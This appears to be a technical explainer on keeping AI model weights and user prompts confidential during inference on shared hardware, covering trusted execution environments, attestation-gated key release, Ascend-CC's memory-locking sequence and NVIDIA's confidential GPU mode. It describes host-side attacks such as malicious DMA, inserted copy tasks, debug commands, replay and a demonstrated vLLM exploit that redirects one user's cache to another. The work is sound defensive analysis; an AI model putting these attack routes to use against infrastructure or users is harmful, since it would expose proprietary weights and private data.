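# Protecting Model Weights and User Inputs in Memory During Repeated AI Inference on Shared Hardware

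## What inference keeps in memory and who could read it

Inference means running a user's input through a trained AI model to produce an output. Large language models usually run on servers with accelerators, which are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs); others are neural processing units (NPUs), smaller versions of which are also found in phones. Few users own such a server, and the company that trained the model may rent it too. The server's memory then holds secrets belonging to people who do not control the server. The model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, are expensive to produce and easy to copy. Users' inputs may contain medical details or business plans.

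Encryption can hide model weights and user inputs on a disk or a network, but a processor cannot multiply an input by a weight without the value of each. Techniques for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes them as too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference, so the machine has to decrypt the weights and inputs first.

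The system must still control which parts of the machine can reach the decrypted values, and for how long. A protected region of memory first receives encrypted data. The system then locks the region by removing the mapping through which the host computer can reach it. The processor decrypts the contents and works on them. Afterwards the system clears the region by overwriting it with zeros, then unlocks it. Weights and user inputs go through these steps at very different rates.

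### One query through a server

When the service starts, before any user sends a query, the CPU reads the model's weights from disk into host memory, the ordinary memory beside the CPU. It then sends them over PCIe, the link between the CPU and its plug-in devices, to the accelerator's own high-bandwidth memory (HBM), where they stay for every later query. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes these steps in vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models. After loading the weights, vLLM does a trial run, measures how much GPU memory remains, and reserves that memory for data derived from users' prompts.

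A prompt arrives in host memory as text. The CPU splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in the model's vocabulary. The numbers stay in a queue until a scheduler selects the request. They then cross PCIe to the GPU, together with other users' tokens. vLLM joins them into one sequence, with masks that restrict each user's computation to that user's own tokens.

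On the GPU, each token becomes a list of numbers that passes through the model's layers. The GPU soon overwrites the intermediate results, called activations. In every layer, the attention mechanism also computes a key and a value for each token. The key determines how strongly the token influences later ones, and the value is the information it contributes to them. Processing a later token requires the keys and values of all the tokens before it, so the GPU keeps them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them.

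The first pass processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer. After that, the model produces one token per pass, and every pass reads all the weights and the user's entire cache. Each new token's number goes over PCIe to the host, where the CPU converts it to text and sends it off. When the answer ends, vLLM returns the cache's memory, in blocks of 16 tokens, to a pool of free blocks without erasing the contents. If a later prompt begins with the same text, vLLM can reuse those blocks until another request needs the space.

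*Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) observes that the CPU in such a system schedules work without reading its content, and that most user data is on the GPU. But the host of an ordinary server still holds the prompt in readable form before it reaches the GPU, and the answer after it leaves.

### A memory budget for Llama-3-8B

Llama-3-8B, which Meta released in 2024, is small enough for the sums to be done by hand. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its dimensions: 32 layers, and 4,096 numbers per token, which 32 attention heads divide into 128 each. To save memory, the 32 heads share 8 sets of keys and values. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, counts 8.03 billion weights, which at 16 bits (two bytes) apiece occupy 16.06 GB. For each token the KV cache needs

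2 × 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB,

where the first 2 stands for one key and one value. *KV-LTM* (2026) has the same sum for the later Llama-3.1-8B. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. At 8,192 tokens, the context length that *Efficient allocation of image recognition and LLM tasks on multi-GPU system* (2025) gives for Llama 3, it takes exactly 1 GiB. At 128,000 tokens it would take 16.8 GB by Singh's count, slightly more than the weights.

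A 2,000-token prompt in English is about 8 KB of text, since Meta's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters per token. The prompt's KV cache is 262 MB, about 33,000 times as large. The table shows such a prompt's path through the server.

| Item | Size | Where it lies | How long it is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 16.06 GB | Disk; host memory during loading; then HBM | As long as the service runs |
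| Prompt as text | About 8 KB | Host memory | Until the CPU has made tokens of it |
| Prompt as tokens (four-byte numbers) | 8 KB | Host memory, PCIe, HBM | Until the first pass begins |
| Activations between two layers | 16 MB | HBM | A fraction of one pass |
| KV cache | 262 MB, plus 128 KiB per token of the answer | HBM | Until the answer ends, or longer if the server reuses it |
| Answer of 500 tokens | About 2 KB as text | HBM, PCIe, host memory | Until the user has it |

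These sizes largely determine how a system can handle each item. A current PCIe link (generation 5, 16 lanes) carries 64 GB per second, so moving the 16 GB of weights across it takes a quarter of a second, not counting decryption. An NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre GPU, reads the same 16 GB from its HBM in under 5 milliseconds, and does so again for every pass. Sending and decrypting the weights for each query would delay every answer and gain little, since the next query needs the same weights. The obvious policy is to decrypt them once and keep them, which leaves a readable copy in memory for as long as the service runs.

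A prompt is the reverse case. Moving and decrypting 8 KB uses almost no bandwidth, but the system has to do it for every query, under a different user's key, and then delete the decrypted text. The KV cache fits neither pattern. It is created inside the accelerator and never has to leave, but it is far too large to handle as casually as the prompt text. It is also tempting to keep, because otherwise a user who returns with a follow-up question has to wait while the GPU recomputes it.

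### Three parties and the hardware they share

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties: the model owner, the user, and the infrastructure operator, which is typically a cloud company. The model owner wants to keep the weights secret from the other two, and the user wants the same for prompts and answers. The operator wants to host the service and be able to assure both that it cannot see their data. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* points out that the operator is also at risk, because a customer's program may contain malicious code and try to break out into the host.

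One company often fills two of these roles. If a developer serves its own model from its own data centre, only the user's data needs protection from the operator. If a hospital runs a licensed model on its own servers, the weights need protection from the machine's owner. The same applies to a model on a phone, where the person who types the prompts also holds the hardware. A user who distrusts the operator still depends on it to install protection. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 50 defences for AI services and found that customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider on their own.

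How the parties share the hardware matters as much as who they are. In the simplest arrangement, a customer has an accelerator to itself and shares the machine only with the operator's software. Often, the operator passes the accelerator from one tenant to the next, so different customers use the same memory in turn. A public chat service puts many users into one serving process at the same time. This is economical because, as Singh explains, a single read of the weights serves every user in the batch. An H100 with 80 GB has room for 488,000 tokens of cache beside the weights of Llama-3-8B, or about 59 users with 8,192 tokens each.

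Operators can also partition one accelerator among several tenants. In *ASCEND-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) consider this pointless for large language models, which filled over 90% of the 32 GB of memory on the NPU they tested. They overstate the case by saying that the KV cache grows with the square of the input length, when it grows linearly, and accelerators with more memory have since become common. Still, their measurement explains why a design for that chip would admit one tenant at a time.

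Isolating the serving process does not separate its users from one another. Shi and colleagues demonstrated this using a flaw in older versions of vLLM that lets an attacker run code in the process. They replaced the function that looks up a request's cache blocks with one that always returned the first request's blocks. Two simulated users, Alice and Bob, then introduced themselves to the model simultaneously, and both received a greeting addressed to Alice. The GPU ran only its normal programs, but the replacement function directed them to the wrong memory. Ordinary bugs can have similar effects. In 2023, OpenAI temporarily took ChatGPT offline after a caching fault showed some users the chat titles and histories of others.

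### The means of isolation

A trusted execution environment (TEE), also commonly called an enclave, is a part of a processor that hardware isolates from the operating system and from whoever runs the machine. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines a TEE as an environment in which outsiders cannot read or alter the data and cannot alter the code. Many TEEs also encrypt memory. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes a memory encryption engine that encrypts data on its way out to memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it.

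A confidential VM applies the idea to a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The hypervisor, the program that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer, can normally read the memory of each, but processor features such as AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX prevent this. Confidential VMs are attractive because the customer's software runs largely unchanged, but the customer must trust everything inside the virtual machine, including an entire operating system.

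None of this helps a remote party who cannot tell a genuine TEE from an imitation. Attestation fills that gap. The hardware computes a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the software it has started, and signs a report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a model owner can use it to release the weights:

- The enclave sends the report to a key server, together with a freshly made public key that the signature also covers.
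- The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the software that the model owner approved.
- If both are in order, it encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's public key, so that only this enclave can open it.

The attestation report identifies the program but does not show that it behaves properly, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic also want the source code open to audit and a build process that others can repeat. They also warn that if the key server belongs to the cloud company, the company may be able to obtain the key without the enclave.

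These systems usually encrypt data with AES-GCM. AES scrambles fixed-size blocks of data using a secret key. GCM extends such a cipher to whole messages and adds a short tag that lets the receiver detect any change. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007) specified GCM as a US standard. Each message needs a starting value that is never reused with the same key. NIST, the US standards agency, says that the security of GCM "depends strongly" on this. If two messages share a key and a starting value, an eavesdropper can work out how they differ. NIST is revising the standard and issued its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) before any new draft.

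Data also moves between the CPU and the accelerator by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes memory without the CPU copying each byte. A unit called the IOMMU (SMMU on Arm processors) checks every access against a table of permitted addresses. The operating system normally fills in that table, but here the operating system is a possible attacker. If both the CPU and the accelerator have a TEE, they can pass encrypted data through a staging buffer, which is unprotected memory that both can access.

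### The threats

The most direct threat is privileged host software. An administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's rights, can read the memory of any ordinary program, attach a debugger or take a snapshot. TEEs are designed mainly to prevent this. They do not stop an operator from refusing to cooperate or switching the service off, and the Confidential Computing Consortium leaves attacks on availability out of scope.

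Malicious DMA can also expose the same data. The host could instruct a device to copy data out of accelerator memory, or keep an old mapping active after the accelerator has begun to decrypt. Encrypting the PCIe link does not prevent this, because the attacker reads the data after it has been decrypted in memory. The accelerator, or another component outside the host's control, must block the access. Ascend-CC, for example, removes the SMMU entries before decryption.

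Reading leftover data doesn't require a break-in. Memory keeps its contents after a program ends unless something overwrites them, so the next tenant, or the next request in the same process, may receive a region that still holds someone else's activations or keys and values.

In a timing attack, an observer who shares the hardware measures how long operations take and infers what caused the differences, without reading any memory. According to Zhou and colleagues, customers of the same service have used the timing of shared caches to infer one another's prompts. It is uncertain how much leaks from inside a TEE. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, warns that others sharing the hardware may be able to see a language model's regular, token-by-token memory accesses even when the model runs inside one, and reports that nobody has studied the question systematically. Both Dhar and colleagues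 and Shi and colleagues exclude side channels, the general name for such indirect leaks, from the threats their systems defend against.

The sources differ on how far TEEs should resist physical attacks. The Consortium counts simple attacks as in scope: tapping a memory bus, plugging in a hostile device, or chilling memory chips so that they keep their contents long enough to be read elsewhere. It excludes invasive attacks on the chip itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), however, describes a trend towards server TEEs that give up physical protection for very low overhead, and concludes that customers must trust the cloud company to guard the hardware. This conflicts with the purpose of TEEs, which are meant to make trust in the operator unnecessary, and it matters most when the owner wants to hide the weights from the operator. HBM helps somewhat because it sits inside the accelerator's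 package and has no exposed bus on the circuit board.

An attacker can also copy a model without accessing its memory, by sending it many prompts and using the answers to work out its weights or train an imitation. Memory protection doesn't prevent this, because the attacker uses only what the service returns to every customer. *SpliTEE* (2026), a design for private inference with a TEE, therefore puts such attacks out of scope. The risk from them depends on how much information the interface returns. Some interfaces return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which gives an attacker more information than text alone.

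## Locking memory and decrypting the weights once

A server's operator can freely copy an encrypted file of weights, so the secrecy of the weights depends on who gets the key. A protected server receives the key only after proving to the key's owner which hardware and software it runs. The accelerator locks its memory, decrypts the weights and keeps them in memory while the service runs.

### Attesting before receiving the key

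*BOLT* (2025), a design for a private data store on secure accelerators, includes the usual steps for attesting an accelerator. The manufacturer gives the device a pair of keys. The private key stays inside the chip, typically in fuses or boot memory, and the manufacturer keeps the public one. Anyone who wants proof sends the device a random number, called a challenge, and the device signs a report that includes it. The challenge shows that the report is new, so the host can't replay one from before somebody replaced the software.

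The host also carries every message between the enclave and the key server, so it could try to get the key by forwarding a genuine report from another machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design prevents this with the new public key, because only the enclave that generated it can decrypt the reply.

The program in the enclave is a general loader. It contains no secrets, because anyone could extract them from its files, and it can serve many different models. Its hash therefore rarely changes, so the model owner has fewer new versions to approve.

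Large models are often encrypted with two keys. One encrypts the weights, and the other, which never leaves the key server, encrypts the first key. The enclave sends the encrypted first key to the server and receives it back in a form it can decrypt. The weights can also exceed the cipher's limit on message size. GCM allows just under 64 GiB per message, so the 16 GB of Llama-3-8B fit in one, but a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 GB and needs at least three, each with its own starting value. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that encrypting many models under one key, or the same model many times, can reach the limit of what the cipher safely allows.

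Attestation also fails if the key server approves an insecure enclave. Many TEEs have a debug mode in which the host can watch the program run, so a key server that accepts an enclave in this mode in effect gives the weights to the host. Similarly, if the model owner fixes a security flaw in the loader but leaves the old version's hash on the approved list, an attacker can run the old version, pass attestation, and use the flaw to get the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

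### Where to keep the key

The easiest place to keep the key is the cloud company's own key-management service, which often already supports attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example from Amazon's cloud of how this can fail. An intruder takes over the model owner's administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, and finds the key that protects them. The intruder cannot read the key, but can edit the policy that controls who may use it, and one edit is enough to decrypt the model without using an enclave.

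A key server on the model owner's machine removes that risk, but the owner then has to build it securely, connect it to the enclave over an outside network, and write software to check attestation reports. That software is easy to get wrong, and a mistake in it lets a fake enclave pass the check.

The key server can also run inside the enclave, so that the key is created there and never leaves. RAND has defined five security levels for model weights, and the top two are meant to withstand state-sponsored thieves and the most capable governments. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, these two levels effectively require the key server to run inside the enclave. This is currently hard because some enclaves have no permanent storage and lose the key when they stop. Keeping the enclave running permanently avoids this but creates other engineering problems.

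The service decrypts the weights only when it starts, so the key server does not have to be reachable the rest of the time. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the server offline except when loading the weights. An attacker who breaks in between loads then cannot request the key from it. They also advise logging every use of the server. The encrypted file is still worth guarding, because a thief can keep a copy until the key leaks or somebody breaks the cipher.

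### What the attested hash covers

Attestation of a confidential VM usually covers the software present when the VM starts, but large services often start more programs later. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem in Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs over many machines. Each machine runs as one confidential VM, and Kubernetes then starts packaged programs, called containers, inside it. Two groups of containers on the same machine have the same attestation report even if they run different code. A key server that checked only this report would give the key for the weights to any program on the machine.

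The company, which sells such a system, adds an identity for each group of containers to the report, in a field the hardware reserves for run-time data. The identity cannot come from the Kubernetes control software, because the operator runs that software and could supply a false identity. In the finished system, a container receives the key only if both its program and its start-up arguments match what the model owner approved. The arguments matter because a serving program may have an option that writes the weights to disk.

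### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in TEEs, released an open format for such conditions, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). It is meant for model owners whose customers insist on running the model on the customers' own infrastructure. The manifest is a file that identifies the weights, lists by hash the serving programs that may use them, and specifies the required hardware evidence. The model's builder and a custodian, who operates the key server, both sign it.

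OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains the procedure in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The serving program requests a single-use challenge and returns an attestation report from the CPU and, if the manifest requires it, from the GPU. The key server checks the signatures, the hashes, whether the report is new, and whether the hardware's certificates have been revoked. It must already know which manifest to trust, because otherwise an attacker could write and sign a permissive manifest and send it with the request.

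WCM also limits how long a permission lasts. The serving program must renew its authorization at set intervals or else stop serving and wipe the key. This lets the builder withdraw a model, but the format cannot carry out the withdrawal alone, because the accelerator has already decrypted the weights and wiping the key does not remove them. A real deployment would also have to clear them from the accelerator's memory, and Siddique warns that a change of state in the Python code does not prove that any memory has been erased. Frequent renewal also needs a server that is nearly always reachable, which conflicts with keeping the key server offline unless a separate server handles renewals.

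The public demonstration of WCM covers much less than the format. It runs the key server and the serving program as one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder for the key. When Siddique ran it, it correctly released the placeholder for the approved hash and withheld it for a different one. But the demonstration loads no weights, starts no enclave, and leaves out the step that encrypts the key for one particular enclave.

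The test suite has similar gaps. Pogorelec reported in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) that all 91 tests pass but use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic check of GPU evidence. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. These runs are better evidence, but the company reported them itself, and a model owner would still have to repeat the test on the machines it plans to use.

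Even a perfect implementation would have two weaknesses. First, an attacker who has extracted a chip's signing key can sign false reports that look exactly like true ones, and researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on confidential computing chips. Second, as with any attestation, an approved program may still have a function that exports the weights.

### From the key to the accelerator

The released key can go to the CPU or directly to the accelerator. If it goes to an enclave on the CPU, that enclave decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them under a key it shares with the accelerator, and sends them to the accelerator, which decrypts them again. With this route, both processors need a TEE, and the weights are readable in both.

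If the accelerator can attest for itself, the key goes straight to it, and the CPU only passes along data that it cannot read. The host then needs no TEE. But the user's device or the accelerator has to do the text processing that the host would do in an ordinary server, such as splitting the prompt into tokens.

Some accelerators have no TEE of their own. The operator can reserve such an accelerator for a single CPU enclave, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that data then travels unencrypted between the enclave and the accelerator, and they do not consider this approach fully secure.

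### Ascend-CC step by step

Ascend-CC, which Dhar and colleagues built at Huawei in 2024 for the company's Ascend 910A NPU, sends the key directly to the accelerator. The host has no TEE, and the design treats everything on it as hostile, including the operating system and the NPU's driver. The host still allocates the memory and submits the work, but it must give up its access to that memory before any secret data appears there.

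With the keys in place, one run of the model goes as follows:

1. The host copies the encrypted model into the NPU's memory.
2. The host copies the encrypted input into a separate region.
3. The NPU locks the memory, including the workspace, the scratch memory that the model needs while it runs.
4. The NPU checks the tasks that the host has submitted.
5. The NPU decrypts the model and the input in place.
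6. The NPU runs the model.
7. The NPU encrypts the output.
8. The NPU unlocks the output, and the host passes it on.
9. The NPU overwrites the input with zeros.
10. The NPU unlocks the input region for the next input.

"In place" means that the decrypted data overwrites the encrypted data at the same addresses. This is possible because GCM adds only a short tag to the length of a message. It is nearly necessary for a large model, because an encrypted and a decrypted copy of Llama-3-8B would together take 32.1 GB, and the NPU has 32 GB.

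The model region goes through the first half of this sequence and then stays as it is. The input region repeats the whole sequence. The table shows both regions over three passes, each starting with a new encrypted input. "Open" means the host can access the region.

| Moment | Model region, pass 1 | Model region, passes 2 and 3 | Input region, passes 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Open, encrypted | Locked, decrypted | Open, encrypted |
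| Lock | Locked, encrypted | Locked, decrypted | Locked, encrypted |
| Decrypt and run | Locked, decrypted | Locked, decrypted | Locked, decrypted |
| Clear | Locked, decrypted | Locked, decrypted | Locked, zeros |
| Unlock | Locked, decrypted | Locked, decrypted | Open, zeros |

Whenever a region in the table is open, it contains only encrypted data or zeros. The steps are ordered so that this stays true even between steps. The same rule applies when the service ends, so the NPU has to clear the weights before it releases their memory.

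### The attack behind each rule

The NPU must lock the memory before decrypting the weights, or the host would have ample time to copy them as they appeared. At the speeds that Dhar and colleagues measured, decrypting Llama-3-8B takes between 2.6 and 10 seconds, while a current PCIe link can carry the whole model in a quarter of a second. Locking must also remove every route to the memory, including cached address translations. The SMMU, like similar units, caches recently used translations, and an old one left there would let the host keep reading the memory after the corresponding entry had been removed from the main table.

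The NPU also has to lock the memory before it checks the tasks. Otherwise, the host could submit harmless tasks, wait for the NPU to approve them, and then swap in others.

The check guards against an attack that locking cannot stop. A model reaches an accelerator as a long series of tasks, each of which runs a small program on data at given addresses. A hostile host could insert a task that copies the weights to a region the host can still read. The lock would not block this task, because it would run on the NPU's own cores, which need access to the decrypted weights. Ascend-CC therefore verifies the tasks before decrypting anything. The NPU must keep enforcing this check between passes, because the weights stay decrypted and an inserted task could read them then just as it could during a run.

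The host also tells the NPU where to put the output, and it could give the address of the weights instead. If the NPU then unlocked that region as output, it would expose the model. Encrypting the region before unlocking it helps, because the host would find only encrypted weights there. But the user holds the output key, so if the user and the operator are working together, or are the same company, they could decrypt the weights. To protect the model owner in that case, the NPU must also refuse any output region that overlaps the model.

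The NPU clears the input region before unlocking it, so if the host interrupts it, the region is either still locked or unlocked and full of zeros. If the NPU unlocked the region first, the host could interrupt it before the clearing and read the user's prompt. The host can still ruin the run by interrupting it, but attacks on availability are out of scope.

Debug commands bypass the sequence. Engineers use them to pause a processor or print out its memory, and the host's driver can normally issue them. The NPU must therefore reject them while it holds decrypted data, which for a resident model is as long as the service runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic ask the same of any accelerator with its own TEE. They extend the requirement to performance counters, which record how a program uses the hardware and can reveal something about its data.

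All of these rules depend on the NPU's own control software, which does the locking and checking. Dhar and colleagues argue informally, attack by attack, that the design is secure. This is a reasonable way to explain its security, but it cannot rule out an attack that nobody thought of, and it does not show that the code follows the design.

### What the steps cost

Dhar and colleagues measured AES-GCM at 1.6 to 6.1 GB per second and found that mapping or unmapping one 4 KB page of memory takes 2.47 microseconds. Both operations take very little time for a user's input. A 2,000-token prompt stored as token numbers occupies two pages, so locking and unlocking it takes about 10 microseconds, and decrypting it takes about 5 microseconds at the slowest measured rate.

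If the cost per page stays the same, unmapping all 3.92 million pages of Llama-3-8B's weights takes 9.7 seconds, which is surprisingly long for an operation that moves no data. By comparison, Dhar and colleagues report load times of 26 seconds for Llama-3-8B and 0.25 seconds for GPT-Neo-125M, a language model with 125 million weights. The table assumes two bytes per weight for both models.

| | GPT-Neo-125M | Llama-3-8B |
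|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 0.25 GB | 16.06 GB |
| Unmapping, at 2.47 µs per page | 0.15 s | 9.7 s |
| Decryption, at 6.1 to 1.6 GB/s | 0.04 to 0.16 s | 2.6 to 10.0 s |
| Both together | 0.19 to 0.31 s | 12.3 to 19.7 s |
| Reported load time | 0.25 s | 26 s |

If the load times include both steps, they are consistent with the per-page figure. Llama-3-8B has at least 6 seconds left for reading the file and copying it to the NPU, while GPT-Neo fits only if decryption runs near the upper end of its range. This does not prove that locking time grows in proportion to the number of pages. Many memory-management units support 2 MB pages. If changing the entry for a 2 MB page took equally long, locking Llama-3-8B would take about 0.02 seconds, which would eliminate the largest avoidable part of the loading time.

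Once the model is loaded, the slowdown is small for long runs. GPT-Neo ran 16.03% slower with 50 tokens and 0.91% slower with about 2,000. This would make sense if most of the added time is the same for every run, because it would then be a smaller share of a longer run.

For the Llama models, the overhead was generally below 0.1%. This figure cannot include the time to lock and decrypt the weights, since a 12-second delay would be as little as 0.1% only in a run of more than three hours. It applies to a server that already has its weights in memory. A service that starts once and then answers queries for weeks can ignore the loading time, but one that starts a new copy of the model whenever demand rises will have the delay each time, and the user who triggered the start will notice it.

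### The workspace and other gaps

Ascend-CC has clear rules for the weights and the input, but not for the workspace, which contains the activations and the KV cache. The NPU locks the workspace with everything else, but Dhar and colleagues specify zeroing only the input region between passes and give no step that clears the KV cache.

This is correct while the model is producing a single answer, because each new token needs the keys and values of the earlier ones. It becomes a risk when the next query comes from a different user. For a 2,000-token prompt to Llama-3-8B, the NPU would erase 8 KB of input and leave 262 MB of data derived from it. The host cannot read this data while the lock holds. But a fault in the model's own tasks could mix it into the next user's answer, and if the NPU unlocked the workspace without clearing it, the host could read all of it. An implementation that followed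 the published steps exactly could make either mistake.

The cache grows linearly with the number of tokens, so going from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens gives a system 4 times as much cache to lock and clear, not 16 times. The paper's mistaken remark that the cache grows quadratically may come from attention's table of comparison scores between pairs of tokens, which does grow quadratically but is temporary.

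The measurements also come from an easier setting than most commercial services. Dhar and colleagues ran one query at a time, with a single tenant on the NPU. A busy server processes dozens of queries together, and they finish at different times. It would need a separate input region for each user, and would have to clear and unlock each one while the others were still in use. The overhead per user might well stay small, given how little time a prompt takes, but the published figures do not cover this case. They also leave out the overhead of any defence against side channels, because the threat model excludes them.

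### Related and later designs

An accelerator TEE that treated the host as untrusted existed before Ascend-CC. In 2023, *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, by Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, presented hardware extensions for Graphcore's AI processors that keep data and models encrypted everywhere except inside the accelerator's chip. As in Ascend-CC, the accelerator provides its own attestation. The Huawei team has since published *GUARDAIN*, by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, another design for generative AI on the same kind of NPU as Ascend-CC.

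On phones, *TZ-LLM* (2025) also lets untrusted software organise the work while trusted software checks it. It uses TrustZone, the TEE in Arm processors, and splits the NPU's driver in two. The control part stays in the ordinary operating system, while the part that handles the data runs in the TEE and verifies what the control part has done. This keeps most of a large and complicated driver out of the TEE, where any bug would endanger the secrets. Like Ascend-CC, TZ-LLM holds the weights in memory while the model generates its answer, although a phone has far less memory to spare. An earlier proposal, sNPU, lets the TEE and ordinary programs share the NPU more flexibly, but needs changes to the hardware.

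NVIDIA's system trusts part of the host and requires a confidential VM on the CPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the system, describes how the protection extends from the CPU to the GPU, starting with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The GPU sets aside a protected region of its memory, so the system, unlike Ascend-CC, does not need to lock and unlock individual regions for each query. *EnclaveX* (2026) builds on the same combination of CPU and GPU TEEs, and uses AES-GCM to encrypt the data that passes between them through staging buffers.

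Because NVIDIA's approach uses a confidential VM, existing programs run without modification. But the software in the VM, which Ascend-CC would treat as hostile, can read the user's prompt and usually the weights on their way to the GPU.

NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper, still release the keys for a session only after the whole chain of attestation checks has succeeded, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The protection also covers NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, which matters for models too large for one GPU. In October 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave announced that it intends to offer the next generation of this protection, at first on selected machines that customers rent whole. Customers' key-management systems will be able to require valid attestation before they release a secret.

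## How decrypted weights are held between queries

A loaded model often stays in memory for weeks, and current hardware keeps outsiders from reading it in one of two ways. A CPU with a TEE encrypts everything it writes to its memory chips and decrypts it when reading it back, so tapping the chips yields ciphertext. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs leave the weights unencrypted in HBM and block every outside route to them, which means that anyone who managed to tap the HBM could read the weights.

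### Encryption on the CPU, access control on the GPU

The CPU's memory controller encrypts each confidential VM's memory with a different temporary key. Descriptions of NVIDIA's system differ on whether it also encrypts GPU memory, but the best evidence, from the IBM and Ohio State study *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, indicates that it does not. The researchers traced NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted calls to the closed parts, and compared the results with the company's white paper and patents. On the H100, units called copy engines decrypt data as they bring it into the protected part of GPU memory and encrypt it again as they take it out, so the data is plaintext while it is there. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) also says that the GPU controls access to its memory (HBM) without encrypting it, but it cites an earlier paper by the same IBM and Ohio State team, so this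 is not independent confirmation. Descriptions may differ because NVIDIA's system does encrypt data on the links to the GPU.

NVIDIA calls the protected part of GPU memory the compute protected region. The host normally reaches a GPU through windows in the host's address space, one for the GPU's control registers and another for its memory. In confidential mode, a firewall on the PCIe link blocks the host from reaching the protected region through the memory window and hides most of the registers. The mode changes only when the GPU resets, and the GPU wipes its memory before the host can read it again.

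The GPU also stops a compute engine that has accessed the protected region from accessing other memory, and any attempt causes a fault. A program that has read the weights therefore cannot copy them to memory the host can read. Ascend-CC prevents the same attack by checking every task. Data leaves the region through the copy engines or the GPU's control processor, both of which encrypt it.

The researchers tested how much the firewall leaves open. Their program acted as a hostile host and read the whole 16 MB register window 4 bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads.

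| Result of a read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |

The host must be able to read a few registers to manage the GPU. But NVIDIA doesn't publish what most of its registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether these 1,042 fields are harmless. The study includes a request for NVIDIA to explain them. The zeros are inconclusive, because a hidden register and an address with no register both return zero. The program only read the registers, so the result does not show whether a host could change a setting by writing to one.

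HBM would be difficult to encrypt mainly because it is so fast. Jain and colleagues call the overhead prohibitive but give no measurement. By a rough estimate, an H100 would need more than 120 AES circuits, plus others to detect tampering. It reads the weights of Llama-3-8B at more than 3 TB per second, while a circuit that processes one 16-byte AES block per clock cycle at 1.6 GHz handles 25.6 GB per second. The added circuits would take a good deal of chip area and power, but this does not look impossible.

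NVIDIA relies instead on the GPU's packaging to protect HBM. To read HBM directly, an attacker would have to open the package and probe dense wiring between the chips, and would probably destroy the chips in the process. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* treats such attacks as out of scope.

### Version numbers and integrity trees

Encryption alone does not protect memory from an attacker who can change its contents. The usual method for both secrecy and tamper detection gives every block of memory a pad, a string of random-looking bits, and a tag. Peng, Yang and colleagues, in *SecNPU*, a 2025 design for a secure NPU, use these formulas:

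pad = AES(key; address, version number)

ciphertext = data XOR pad

tag = hash(key; ciphertext, address, version number)

XOR flips each data bit where the pad has a 1, and applying the same pad again restores the data. Because the pad depends on the block's address, identical weights in different places have different ciphertexts. The pad also depends on a version number that goes up with every write to the block, so no pad is used twice. Reusing a pad would reveal how the old data differed from the new, as repeating a starting value does in GCM.

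An attacker who alters a block cannot compute the matching tag without the key. Moving a block and its tag to another address also fails, because the tag depends on the address. The attacker can still try replay, which means recording a block and its tag, waiting for the processor to overwrite them, and putting the old pair back. The version number prevents this only if the processor knows the current one. The chip has no room for one version number per block, so the processor stores them in the same untrusted memory, where the attacker can replace them too.

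An integrity tree solves this problem. The processor computes tags over groups of version numbers, then tags over groups of those tags, and so on until one tag remains, which it keeps on the chip. To check a block, it follows the path from the block's version number up to that tag.

This takes a lot of memory and bandwidth for a large model. With the 64-byte blocks that CPUs normally use, the weights of Llama-3-8B fill 251 million blocks. At 8 bytes each, their version numbers take up 2 GB, and a tree in which every node covers eight entries has ten levels. An ordinary program uses the same data repeatedly, so an on-chip cache saves much of the work, but a language model reads all its weights in every pass before it returns to any of them, so the processor has to fetch the version numbers again each time. That adds one-eighth to the memory traffic, and 8-byte tags add another eighth.

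### One version number for a whole model

Weights avoid most of this overhead because they do not change while the service runs. The accelerator writes each block once, during loading, so all blocks can share one version number, kept on the chip, instead of having 251 million in memory. The weights need no integrity tree because an attacker has no version numbers in memory to tamper with, and no older data exists under the current number.

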